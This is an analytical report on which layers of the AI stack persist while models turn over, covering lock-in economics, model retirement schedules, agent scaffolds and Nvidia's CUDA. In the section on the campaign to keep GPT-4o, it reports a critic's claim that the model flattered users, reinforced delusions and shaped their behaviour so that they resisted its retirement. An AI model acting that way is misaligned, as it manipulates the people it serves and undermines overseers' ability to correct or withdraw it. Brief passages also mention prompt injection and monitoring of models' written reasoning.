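# Layers of the AI stack that stay fixed while models turn over

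## What the AI stack is and what it means for a layer to be locked in

The AI stack is the set of components that a working AI system depends on, from the chips in a data centre to the window where a user types. Each component is a layer, meaning that engineers can in principle replace it while keeping the others. The layers change at very different speeds. The fast layers include the models, since AI companies release new ones every few months, and the software around them, which is rewritten about as often. The slow layers usually last for many generations of models. For example, most language models (AI systems that process and produce text) still use a network design from 2017.

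The difference in speed matters for safety because faults and protections in a slow layer carry over to each new model. It also matters whether anyone could still change such a layer, and how difficult that would be. Economists have long asked this kind of question about railways and typewriters, and most of the useful concepts come from their work.

### One request, from message to chip

Suppose a user types "What is the capital of Peru?" into a chat application. The application adds the company's standing instructions, any earlier conversation and often a description of tools the model can use, such as web search. This software around the model is called the scaffold. It puts everything in the chat format, a convention that marks which text comes from the company, which from the user and which from the assistant.

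A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. It replaces each token with its number in a fixed list, commonly of tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand entries, and from then on the system handles only numbers.

The numbers go into a Transformer, a design from 2017, which turns each token into a long row of numbers and passes the rows through many similar blocks in sequence. Each block applies attention, which mixes into a token's row some information from the tokens before it, and then transforms each row separately. The intermediate numbers, called activations, differ from request to request. The blocks compute them using weights, which are numbers that stay the same for every request. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. People mostly use "a model" to mean one particular set of weights.

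The last block produces a score for every token in the list. The system turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. After "The capital of Peru is", the token for "Lima" might get 0.98 and all the others together 0.02. The system picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next. In the basic version of this procedure, a 300-token answer takes 300 rounds.

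Programmers write the Transformer in a framework such as PyTorch, a library that supplies ready-made operations on large tables of numbers and, during training, works out how each weight should change. The framework passes those operations to lower-level software (CUDA, on Nvidia's chips), which splits them into pieces that thousands of arithmetic units carry out at once. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication. The results then pass back up the stack to the tokenizer, which converts them into text, and the user reads "Lima".

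Other parts of the stack are used before the user types anything. The weights start out as random numbers. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the developer has the network predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, much of it from web pages collected by the non-profit Common Crawl. The training objective, called next-token prediction, is to adjust the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. In post-training, the developer uses examples, feedback and reinforcement learning (training by reward) to turn a network that merely continues text into an assistant that answers questions. The training text and the training objective are not present while a request is running, but both have shaped the weights.

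### Path dependence, switching costs and lock-in

Path dependence means that the options available now depend on the order of past choices. Puffert illustrates it with the width of railway track in *Path Dependence*, a survey of the economics. Over half of the world's railway routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. The engineer George Stephenson knew that gauge from a tramway for horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle and used it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for others. Engineers have usually favoured a wider gauge. Stephenson's rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches, and if they had won, the world's trains might well run on track of a different width.

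Puffert takes from the economic historian Paul David three conditions under which an old choice persists: the parts of a system have to fit one another, users gain by sharing a technique, and investments are hard to reverse. The AI stack meets all three. A model's weights work only with the tokenizer they were trained with. Programmers gain by using the framework that others have already written code for. A company that has filled a data centre with one firm's chips cannot easily recover the money it spent.

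A switching cost is what a user of one technology must spend or lose to move to another. According to Klemperer's *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005), it arises whenever a buyer makes an investment specific to the current seller that they would have to repeat with a new one, such as time spent learning a program. Network effects are a separate force that ties users to a product because it gains value as other people adopt it. This can happen indirectly, as when more owners of a machine attract more software for it.

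A choice is locked in when abandoning it would cost any single actor more than that actor would gain, even if everyone would gain by abandoning it together. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of the environmental risks of AI, instead reserves the term for cases where a past choice puts the alternatives effectively out of reach. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on whether present events can fix the course of civilisation, describes the term as awkward because it excludes a society whose rulers could change course but never will. The first, economic definition is more useful for chips and software because one can try to find out what leaving would cost and who would have to pay.

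### Arthur's model of competing technologies

Lock-in can happen without anybody making a mistake, as the economist W. Brian Arthur showed with a small model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

Two technologies, A and B, are open to everyone. Users arrive one at a time in random order, and each makes one permanent choice. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology improves as it gains adopters, because people learn how to use it and fix its faults. In Puffert's version, which replaces the letters in Arthur's payoffs with numbers, a user who prefers B gets 10 from B and 8 from A, plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter of the one they choose. A user who prefers A gets 10 from A and 8 from B, plus the same 0.1 per earlier adopter.

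Write n<sub>A</sub> and n<sub>B</sub> for the numbers of earlier adopters. The user who prefers B will nevertheless take A when

8 + 0.1 n<sub>A</sub> > 10 + 0.1 n<sub>B</sub>, that is, when n<sub>A</sub> − n<sub>B</sub> > 20.

| Earlier adopters of A | Earlier adopters of B | Payoff from A to a user who prefers B | Payoff from B to the same user | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 | B |
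| 30 | 20 | 11 | 12 | B |
| 80 | 60 | 16 | 16 | tie |
| 81 | 60 | 16.1 | 16 | A |
| 150 | 50 | 23 | 15 | A |

Once either A or B leads by 21, every newcomer takes the leader whatever their taste, and the lead can only grow. Until then, A's lead over B goes up or down by one with each arrival, like the running score in a series of coin tosses. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical restatement, treats the two points as absorbing barriers, which means the score eventually reaches one of them and never comes back. If users who face a tie follow their own taste, that takes 441 arrivals on average (21 times 21), and the chance that A wins from a lead of x is (x + 21)/42.

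This formula shows why small early events can decide which technology takes the whole market. Suppose the first ten users all come from one university class. A's chance of taking the market is 31/42, or 74 percent, if the class prefers A, and 26 percent if it prefers B. The preference of ten people thus changes A's chance by 48 percentage points, even though the technologies are equally good and the public is evenly divided. "Early" here means before the lead passes 20, so ten extra users of B would change nothing if they arrived when A led by a hundred.

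All of this depends on the 0.1. If it were zero, everyone would follow their own taste, the market would settle near an even split, and the class of ten would have a negligible effect on the average. Arthur's earlier paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), also covers technologies that get worse as more people adopt them, such as hydroelectric power, where builders use up the best dam sites first. In these cases, newcomers drift towards whichever technology is behind, and both survive. Both can also survive if the benefit of extra adopters levels off. This could apply to software, where the millionth user may add very little that the first hundred thousand did not.

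Lock-in also makes ordinary policy less effective. With 150 adopters of A and 50 of B, a subsidy of 1 for choosing B changes no one's choice, because even people who prefer B are 8 better off with A. A subsidy above 12 moves everyone to B at once. Arthur describes trying to keep two such technologies in balance as a razor's edge.

So far neither technology is better overall. In a variant that Puffert also reproduces, every user gets 10 from A plus 0.1 per adopter, but 4 from B plus 0.3 per adopter. With 90 adopters, each user would get 31 from B but only 19 from A. The first user still chooses A, because 10 is more than 4, and every later user does the same, so B is never adopted.

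The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, think outcomes of this last sort are rare. People who can see that B would be better have a reason to act, and if somebody owns B, the owner can sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. They think most other cases of path dependence are harmless, because the path was either fine all along or looks regrettable only with knowledge nobody had at the time. They count an outcome as a market failure only if people knew of a better option and could feasibly have reached it. Puffert answers that people usually lack foresight, and that an outcome can be costly and worth studying even if no one was to blame for it.

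I don't think either side wins that exchange in general, and this report doesn't need a winner, because the layers of the AI stack differ on the point in dispute. Nvidia owns its chip designs and can price and promote them with the long term in mind. Nobody owns next-token prediction, so no firm stands to profit from defending it, or from covering the early losses of a rival training objective that others could then copy for free.

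### Three reasons why a layer stays

A layer may have lasted because it is still the best option. If people starting without old equipment would choose it again, it isn't locked in. But this is hard to judge, because adoption itself makes a technology better. Puffert cites nuclear power, where the economist Robin Cowan traced the dominance of the light-water reactor to its origin in submarines and to the political hurry of the Cold War. Engineers then gained experience with that design, which made it the sensible choice for the next plant, though another design might have been superior with as much work behind it. A new kind of neural network has the same disadvantage when researchers compare it with one that thousands of people have spent years tuning.

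A layer may also stay fixed because replacing it is too expensive. Puffert reports that many railway engineers would choose a broader gauge today if the choice were open, but don't think the gain would justify the expense of converting. Still, it is easy to overestimate how much users lose by keeping such a layer. David's famous example was the QWERTY keyboard, which he held to be far worse than the later Dvorak layout. Liebowitz and Margolis reviewed the experiments behind that claim, found them dubious, and pointed to studies that put Dvorak's advantage at two to six percent. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman has estimated about ten percent. Whichever figure is right, typists stay with QWERTY, so a layer can be locked in even when its users lose only a modest amount by keeping it.

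The third possibility is that only the name has stayed the same. The track gauge itself has persisted and is still 1,435 millimetres, but most technologies are less rigid. Arthur notes that the steam car of 1904 came in dozens of forms. Engineers have also changed the Transformer since 2017, including how it represents word order and, in many models, the part of each block that follows attention. A rough test is whether an old part would still fit. If it would not, the layer seems locked in partly because its name hasn't changed, and a safety method that worked on the old version may have stopped working without anyone noticing.

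### The argument from turnover

The obvious evidence against lock-in in AI is how quickly new models replace old ones. The best model is seldom still the best a few months later, and users can often switch to a competitor by picking another entry in a menu. If early choices bound the field, the first successful chatbots should still dominate, but they do not. According to this argument, whatever is wrong with today's AI will disappear along with today's models.

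This turnover happens at the surface of the stack. Puffert points out that none of the early railways' gauge-specific equipment remains in use. The gauge itself has survived because new wheels had to fit the old track, and new track had to fit the old wheels. Fast change in one layer may even depend on another layer staying fixed. A railway can buy its next locomotive from any of several makers because they all build to the same gauge. Similarly, a software company can change models in an afternoon because the new model accepts the same kind of chat messages as the old one.

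Several recent works describe how layers could become locked in. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that early decisions about architecture, data and interfaces leave "foundational imprints" on later systems. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes models, tools, training data, benchmarks and engineers' skills as reinforcing one another. *Expert Assessment* adds that minds and institutions also become locked in, because once a paradigm such as the Transformer prevails, it shapes industry standards, teaching and research priorities. These mechanisms are plausible, but describing them doesn't measure how strongly any given layer resists replacement.

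Klemperer summarises the usual course of such markets as early instability and later lock-in, so the present turnover among models might be the early stage. Forethought makes a similar point about civilisation as a whole, comparing it to a roulette wheel that is wildly unpredictable while it spins and then settles in one slot. But if stability counts as proof of lock-in and turnover counts as a sign that lock-in is coming, no evidence could count against the theory. A layer's long life alone proves little, since the layer may have lasted just because it is good. Whether lock-in exists therefore has to be argued separately for each layer.

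### Questions for each layer

One way to check whether a layer is locked in is to ask when developers last replaced it and what they replaced it with. The date is the easiest part to establish, and it rules out some claims immediately. Knowing what the replacement was reveals layers that have changed in everything but name.

Lock-in comes from the difference between what it costs one actor to leave alone and what it costs if everyone moves together. Britain's small coal wagons are an example. Puffert cites an estimate that larger modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 percent and given society a return of about 24 percent a year. But a railway would have saved little until a large share of the old wagons had gone. Many of those belonged to collieries and other owners who were legally entitled to compensation, so the investment did not pay for the railways.

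Layers differ in who could change them. The wagons went out of use only after the state had nationalised both the railways and the mines and could make the decision alone. North America's railways agreed on a common gauge among themselves once long-distance traffic made it worthwhile. In the AI stack, control ranges from a single company, which can redesign its own chat format for its next model, to a research community with no one in charge.

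A locked-in layer can affect safety in several ways. It can block a safeguard. The researcher Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for the way ideas succeed partly because they suit the available chips and software. A network design that is easier to inspect but runs slowly on those chips may therefore never get a proper trial. A locked-in layer can also carry a hazard, as when a poisoned web page in a shared archive reaches every developer who trains on that archive. Or it can support a safeguard, as when overseers check a model's written reasoning, which they can do only while models reason in text. One layer may have more than one of these effects, so replacing it to remove a hazard could also remove a protection.

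## How quickly models and the software around them are replaced

Models are the layer whose lifespan is easiest to measure, because developers announce when they will withdraw them. Most companies that use a model reach it through an API, a service to which their own programs send requests. Once the developer withdraws a model, those requests either fail or go to a different model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's *Deprecations* and the version tables that Google keeps for its cloud customers provide enough information to work out how long many models lasted.

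### From release to shutdown

| Model | Developer | First date | Shutdown or rerouting | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 26 March 2026 | 36 |
| GPT-4o (first version) | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 29 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 22 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (due) | 16 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 |
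| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (first version) | Google | 24 May 2024 | 24 May 2025 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | 5 February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Google | 18 November 2025 | 9 March 2026 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 2 |

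For OpenAI and Anthropic, the first date is the one in the model's full name, which can be slightly earlier than the public release.

OpenAI's models have lasted for less and less time, from three years for GPT-4 to sixteen months for GPT-5. Part of that decline is an artefact, because a list of retired models can't yet include a 2025 model that will last three years. Anthropic's recent models have mostly lasted a little over a year, and the tentative retirement dates it sets for new ones are at least a year after release. For example, it released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and does not plan to retire it before 9 November 2027.

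Google has recently been much faster. According to its release notes, Google launched Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026 and began sending all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash eight weeks later. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google introduced on 13 October as its most capable model, will have lasted nine weeks when requests for it start going to Gemini 4 Carbon on 15 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reposts Google's announcements. Customers' programs will keep working because both models accept the same kind of request. But a company that tested its application on Argon will then be running a different model under the same name, without having changed its code, and any safety testing it did on Argon will no longer describe what its users get.

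A shortage of chips is a large part of the reason for these closures, so a layer that changes slowly is speeding up the turnover of models. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and in a separate post on Claude Opus 3, it says the cost of keeping old models available is roughly proportional to their number.

Google's tables also allow a rough test of whether models stay available longer when they are harder to replace. An embedding model turns a text or image into a list of numbers, which lets a program search a collection by meaning. Lists from two models usually can't be compared, so changing the model means processing the whole collection again. Google released an embedding model on 12 February 2024 and the chat model Gemini 1.0 Pro three days later. It retired the chat model after 14 months but planned to keep the embedding model until April 2027, more than three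 years after its release. Google retired another embedding model after 17 months, so the pattern isn't uniform, but the comparison suggests that models turn over quickly partly because most customers store nothing that depends on a particular one.

### First place and market share

Models lose first place long before they disappear. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and July 2026, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Smith (2026) reports similar turnover on LMArena, where people vote on anonymous answers. The average leader there holds first place for about 35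 days and leaves the top ten in around seven months.

A new leader may be only slightly better than the old one. In mid-July 2026, the top three models on the index from Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, were within three points of one another, and four of the top ten had come out since 8 July. The lead can also pass between models from the same company. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was first on the index in July, and another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, was first by 6 August.

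Rankings don't show whether people actually switch. The best public evidence on this concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 of them. One of their measures is the share of newly adapted models that people built on each family:

| Model family | Developer | Peak share of new adaptations | Month |
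|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral AI, France | 57% | December 2023 |
| Llama | Meta, US | 44% | August 2024 |
| Qwen | Alibaba, China | 69% | February 2026 (latest month) |

Usage can move even faster. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to many models. Among the ten open models used most on OpenRouter each month, Llama's share of the text handled fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero by August, when no Llama model made the top ten. DeepSeek's share reached 75.6 percent in June 2025 and fell to 31.1 percent by January 2026. By then, a model that Xiaomi had released in December had 27.2 percent.

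Old open-weight models stay in use, though. Llama still accounted for about a tenth of new adaptations in early 2026, although Meta had released little in the previous year. By May 2026, Llama 3.1 8B, from July 2024, had more total downloads than any other model of about its size. Total downloads favour older models, and many come from automated systems. The share of new adaptations is stronger evidence, because those developers could have started from something newer. They may have code, experience or earlier results that depend on Llama, whereas someone sending requests through OpenRouter only has to change the model name to switch.

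### Agent programs, libraries and coding tools

The scaffold around a model often lasts no longer than the model. In the spring of 2023, two programs became famous for making GPT-4 work towards a goal without further prompting from the user. Auto-GPT asked the model to write its thoughts, a plan and one command in a fixed format. It then ran the command, added the result to the next prompt and repeated the cycle. BabyAGI did something similar with a list of tasks. The first version of GPT-4 outlasted the original versions of both programs. Within about two years, BabyAGI's author had archived the original and Auto-GPT's developers had moved on to a different product.

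Orchestration libraries supply ready-made parts for such programs. The best known, LangChain, dates from October 2022 and is still widely used. But with version 1.0, in October 2025, its developers moved the original "chains" of prompts into a separate package for older code. LangChain has kept its name, but much of it has been replaced, judging by whether an old part would still work with it.

The AI companies' own tools have lasted no longer. OpenAI's Assistants API stored conversations and ran tools for developers. OpenAI closed the first version in December 2024 and scheduled the second to close in August 2026. It then scheduled Agent Builder, a roughly year-old visual tool for assembling agents, to close on 30 November 2026. Google launched its Interactions API in December 2025, renamed one of its fields eight days later, and restructured its requests and responses the following spring.

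Coding agents, which edit files and run programs on a user's behalf, are the newest kind of scaffold. The start-up Cognition presented its agent Devin in March 2024, and such tools became ordinary in 2025. Artificial Analysis wrote in its review of 2025 that they had transformed software engineering by the end of the year, though it overstated their newness by saying that they did not exist when the year began. Companies are already replacing parts of these agents. When OpenAI withdrew an early coding model in February 2026, it also stopped supporting a command-running tool that worked only with that model. Google replaced its Antigravity agent after four months. Customers who only read the agent's final answers had to change one name, but for those who ran its tools on their own machines, most of the file tools had new names and rearranged inputs.

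### Why scaffolds date so quickly

Much of a scaffold compensates for a particular model's weaknesses. Auto-GPT needed code to extract commands from GPT-4's text and handle formatting errors. In June 2023 OpenAI released models trained to return commands in a structured form, which made most of that code unnecessary. Early programs also split long documents into pieces and looked up the relevant ones, because the standard GPT-4 could accept only about 8,000 tokens at once. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, from November 2026, accepts a million. People still use lookup for very large collections, but no longer need it for a single long report.

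Developers have also lost some settings, such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. Anthropic removed it and two related settings from the October 2026 version of its API, and tells developers to steer the model with written instructions instead.

In other cases, the company's service takes over the work while the model stays the same. Since November 2026, Google's API has been able to search a customer's library of tools and give the model only the ones it needs, which customers' own code used to do. This is convenient but probably makes leaving harder, because a customer who moves to a competitor without that feature has to rebuild it.

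Scaffolds sometimes grow as models improve. Google's newer Antigravity agent has more tools than the old one, including two for searching files, which the old agent did with general commands. A better model also can't replace access to a company's files or a rule about who must approve a payment, because these exist outside the model. The conventions for passing messages and tool requests have lasted longer than most of the programs that use them.

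Many safety protections sit in this layer. Google's Computer Use tool, for example, lets a model operate a browser or desktop. When Google extended it to Gemini 3.5 Flash in June 2026, the release included configurable safety policies and a detector for prompt injection (hidden instructions in a web page or document that try to redirect the model). Less than four months later, Google began sending that model's requests to a newer one. A protection that worked with one model needs testing again with the next, and on this schedule a thorough test of a model could take up much of the time it is in use.

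### What survives a retirement

A company that retires a model keeps most of what went into making it. It reuses the training text, code and methods for shaping behaviour in the successor, usually with changes. A model's outputs can also become training material, even for another company's model. DeepSeek trained versions of Qwen and Llama on answers from its own R1 model, and Lambert and Brand count 24.7 million downloads of one of the Qwen versions. Some of a model's faults may spread this way. Anyone who argues that today's problems will disappear with today's models therefore needs evidence that those problems have not carried over to the next ones.

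On the customer's side, test cases carry over best when models change. OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests through the old and new models and compare the results before switching. It also suggests asking its coding agent, Codex, to convert their software, which could make switching much less work if Codex does it well.

When a model is shut down, customers lose any versions of it they have fine-tuned (trained further on their own examples). They may also need to rewrite their prompts. On OpenAI's forum page *About the Deprecations category*, one developer complained that small changes in a model can break many uses.

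Outside researchers also lose access when a model is retired, which Anthropic lists among the downsides. If someone reports that a model deceived its users and the developer then withdraws the model, others can't repeat the experiment. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights for the long term and hopes to make past models available again, but has set no date. Anyone who kept a copy of an open-weight model can still run the test.

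### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Some users don't want the newer model. According to the training company LPCentre, OpenAI removed older models without warning when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored access after the change caused confusion. Many people had grown attached to GPT-4o and campaigned to keep it. OpenAI then scheduled its removal from the API in stages: the version modelled on ChatGPT in February 2026, the first dated version in October, and the last two in January 2027, about 17 months after GPT-5 launched.

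VentureBeat reports that one critic, Terre, attributed users' loyalty to GPT-4o to the model's own flaws. Terre argued that training on human feedback had made it prone to flatter users, mirror their emotions and reinforce delusions, and that it had shaped people's behaviour in ways that led them to resist its retirement. If so, their attachment is a safety problem because it makes a faulty model harder to withdraw.

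The campaign alone doesn't prove Terre's claim. In November 2026, a developer on OpenAI's forum asked the company to keep two models that only read text aloud, because "familiar voices matter". Those models can't flatter anyone, so people can defend a model just because they are used to it. Evidence for the claim would have to come from GPT-4o's conversations.

Attachment to a model makes switching harder for users, who have no say in when it is retired. So far, this attachment has mostly delayed retirements. Anthropic went further with Claude 3 Opus, keeping it available after retirement partly because so many users loved it, but said it could not afford to do this for every model.

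## Nvidia chips and the CUDA software

Most of the chips that AI companies free up by retiring old models come from Nvidia. Nvidia also replaces its chips, but less often than the companies replace their models. Epoch AI dates the first shipments of the A100 to June 2020, the H100 to late 2022 and the B200 to late 2024. Nvidia's CUDA software has stayed in use through all of these changes. Nvidia released it in 2007 so that programmers could use its graphics chips for calculations other than graphics, and a program written for one generation of chips will usually still run on the next.

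### How CUDA works

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, has thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. To add two lists of a million numbers, for example, a programmer writes a kernel, a small program that adds one pair, and CUDA runs a million copies of it in parallel. The chip handles the copies in groups of 32, and all the copies in a group normally carry out the same instruction at the same time.

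It is fairly easy to get the right answer this way but harder to get it quickly, because a GPU calculates much faster than it can fetch numbers from its memory. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but its memory delivers only about 1.7 trillion such numbers in that time. To use its full arithmetic capacity, the chip has to do nearly 600 operations for every number it moves. Adding two lists takes one operation for every three numbers moved (two read and one written), so almost all of that capacity goes unused.

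Matrix multiplication suits the chip far better. Multiplying two tables of n by n numbers takes about 2n³ operations but involves only 3n² numbers, or 2n/3 operations per number, which is about 2,700 when n = 4,096. A kernel benefits from this only if it loads small tiles of each table into the fast memory beside the arithmetic units and reuses them many times before loading more. The best tile size differs from chip to chip.

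Few programmers want to work this out themselves, so Nvidia does it for them. Its cuBLAS library contains tuned kernels for matrix multiplication, and cuDNN covers other neural-network operations, including attention. NCCL handles communication between chips. When thousands of GPUs train one model, they typically work on different pieces of text and calculate different adjustments to the weights. NCCL combines the adjustments so that all the chips continue with the same weights. Inside a group of GPUs, this data travels over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection, which is many times faster than ordinary data-centre networking. Nvidia sells most of its recent chips for racks that link 72 GPUs with NVLink.

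All of these parts have equivalents elsewhere. AMD, the second-largest maker of GPUs, has its own versions of the three libraries and a programming language, HIP, that closely resembles CUDA. Much of the dependence on Nvidia comes from what customers add themselves. A laboratory writes its own kernels for operations that the libraries handle badly, builds tools to find faults in runs that last for months, and hires engineers who have spent years learning how Nvidia's chips behave. Researchers usually publish their code for CUDA first because most of their readers have Nvidia chips, which gives new buyers a reason to choose Nvidia. The CUDA licence also forbids customers to reverse-engineer the output of Nvidia's tools to translate it for other companies' chips.

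### Moving a training run to another chip

If a laboratory moves its next training run to a different company's chips, most of its ordinary code needs few changes, because frameworks such as PyTorch support several kinds of chip. Its own kernels are harder to move. A tool can translate much of the CUDA code into HIP, but a kernel that relies on groups of 32 threads may run slowly or give wrong answers on AMD's data-centre chips, which have traditionally used groups of 64. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), designed for neural networks, don't work in such groups at all, so engineers have to rewrite those kernels from scratch.

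The laboratory also has to divide the model among the chips differently. A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so engineers split it and place the parts that exchange the most data on chips with the fastest links between them. A plan made for racks of 72 GPUs won't suit TPUs, which Google connects in a grid where each chip has direct links only to its neighbours.

Even a correct port produces slightly different numbers. A chip that kept only three significant digits would round 1,004 to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice would still give 1,000. Adding the two 4s first would give 8, and then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they still round, and different chips add numbers in different orders. The resulting differences are usually harmless, though they can hide a real mistake or make training unstable. The laboratory therefore trains small models on both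 chips, compares how quickly their errors fall, and finds the cause of any gap before committing to a full run.

Such mistakes can get past a company's tests. Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and in September 2025 it explained three faults that had made Claude's answers worse. One came from the TPU compiler, the software that turns a program into instructions for the chip. Under some conditions, it caused a fast method for finding the most probable tokens to return the wrong ones. Anthropic's usual evaluations did not catch it. So a safety test run on one kind of chip is slightly weaker evidence about how the same model behaves on another.

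Staying with Nvidia also involves rewriting code. *FlashAttention-3* (2024), by Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, describes new kernels for attention on the H100. The previous version, written for older Nvidia chips, used 35 percent of the H100's arithmetic capacity, while the new one used up to 75 percent. The old code still worked, but a laboratory needed new code to get the speed it had paid for. An estimate of the work involved in leaving Nvidia should therefore count only the work beyond what each new Nvidia chip would require.

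That extra work costs roughly the same whether a company then buys a thousand chips or a million. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a port costs $200 million in salaries and delays, and the other chip is $5,000 cheaper for the same performance. The company breaks even at 40,000 chips. A university with 500 GPUs would save only $2.5 million on chips, so it would lose money by switching. The largest buyers could save much more. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, and that Nvidia earns $33,000 to $42,000 for each one it sells in its usual systems. CUDA can therefore lock in a university even if it can't lock in a buyer as large as Google.

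### The hardware lottery

When most researchers use similar chips, the chips influence which ideas they pursue. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that ideas can win or lose because of how well they suit the available hardware rather than on their merits.

Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were then bad at matrix multiplication, and the field took deep networks seriously only decades later. GPUs, developed for graphics, turned out to be good at matrix multiplication. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

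Hooker also cites capsule networks as a possible loser. They were meant to help image recognition cope better with rotated objects, but their unusual operations ran very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, though reasonably well on ordinary processors. Nobody knows whether they would have succeeded on chips designed for them, and Hooker acknowledges that such questions are hard to answer.

The Transformer fits her account well in one respect. During training, the whole passage is available, so a Transformer can process thousands of tokens at once by multiplying large tables. The recurrent networks it displaced read one token at a time. For a single passage, each step multiplies a table of weights by one row of numbers, which takes about two operations per weight, while an H100 needs nearly 600 for each weight it reads from memory to stay fully busy. Processing many passages side by side helps, but each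 step still has to wait for the one before. The timing also fits, because neither company could have designed its chips around the Transformer's success. Google was using TPUs by 2015, and Nvidia announced its first chip with dedicated matrix units in May 2017, a month before the Transformer paper appeared.

Hardware can't fully explain the Transformer's success, because it also translated better than the systems it was compared with. Its advantage on the chip shrinks when it generates text, because it produces one token at a time, much like a recurrent network. Companies accept this and process many users' requests together to use the hardware more efficiently.

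Chips do adapt to good ideas, which is the usual objection to Hooker. Nvidia's H100, for example, came with features specifically for speeding up Transformers. Hooker accepts this, and expected new chips to support networks with many of their weights removed, which earlier chips handled badly. But she also reports that a specialised chip pays off only if its use lasts more than three years, so designers concentrate on methods that already have commercial users. A new idea therefore has to do well on hardware made for older ones before anyone will build hardware for it. A network designed to be easy to inspect is at a particular disadvantage, because few chip buyers currently pay for that benefit.

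### Nvidia's share of AI computing power

Estimates of Nvidia's position range from about 60 to 90 percent, depending on what they count. 财联社's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, gives it about 90 percent of the market for AI accelerators. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) puts its share of AI computing power at about three-fifths. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* breaks down shipments in the last quarter of 2025, converting each chip's peak speed into an equivalent number of H100s:

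| Chip designer | H100 equivalents shipped, Q4 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

Nvidia's share of sales would be higher than its share of computing power. Google keeps most of its TPUs for itself, so they hardly appear in sales figures, and Nvidia charges far more than its chips cost to make. Computing power is the better measure of lock-in because it shows how much work already runs without CUDA.

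All of these numbers are estimates. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's shipments by dividing its revenue by the likely price of each chip. This method can be checked against figures that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave for chips shipped outside China by October 2025. Epoch's total for the H100 generation was 4.3 million, compared with Huang's 4 million, and its total for the next generation was 2.5 million, compared with his 3 million. The estimates for Google are less direct, since Epoch has to infer Google's spending from comments by Broadcom, the company that helps produce TPUs. Part of the apparent decline in Nvidia's share since 2022 is due to Epoch counting TPUs only from 2023.

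Chip ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI compared the four largest owners and found that Google had the most, mainly because of its TPUs.

### Training without Nvidia

Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, so a company can build models near the top of the rankings without CUDA. Google began designing its own chips before large language models existed and developed the software alongside them, so it didn't have to switch from Nvidia to train Gemini.

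Anthropic is a better test, because it doesn't make chips. It trains and runs Claude on TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia GPUs. In October 2025, it announced plans to use up to a million TPUs, and that month Amazon opened a group of data centres for Anthropic with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips. Anthropic has since signed contracts worth tens of billions of dollars for other companies' chips, according to 财联社. Using several kinds of chips requires the company to maintain several versions of its most important code, but it can buy from whoever has chips available, which matters a great deal during a shortage.

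OpenAI is also spreading its purchases across suppliers. In October 2025, it agreed to install AMD chips that will draw six gigawatts of power in total, and it has been developing a chip called Jalapeno with Broadcom. 财联社 reports that AMD's data-centre revenue more than doubled in a year, to $6.7 billion in one quarter of 2026. These purchases are weaker evidence about training than Google's example, since companies can buy such chips just to run finished models. Running a finished model takes fewer kernels than training one, and a fault spoils some answers instead of months of training.

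### Triton and AI-written kernels

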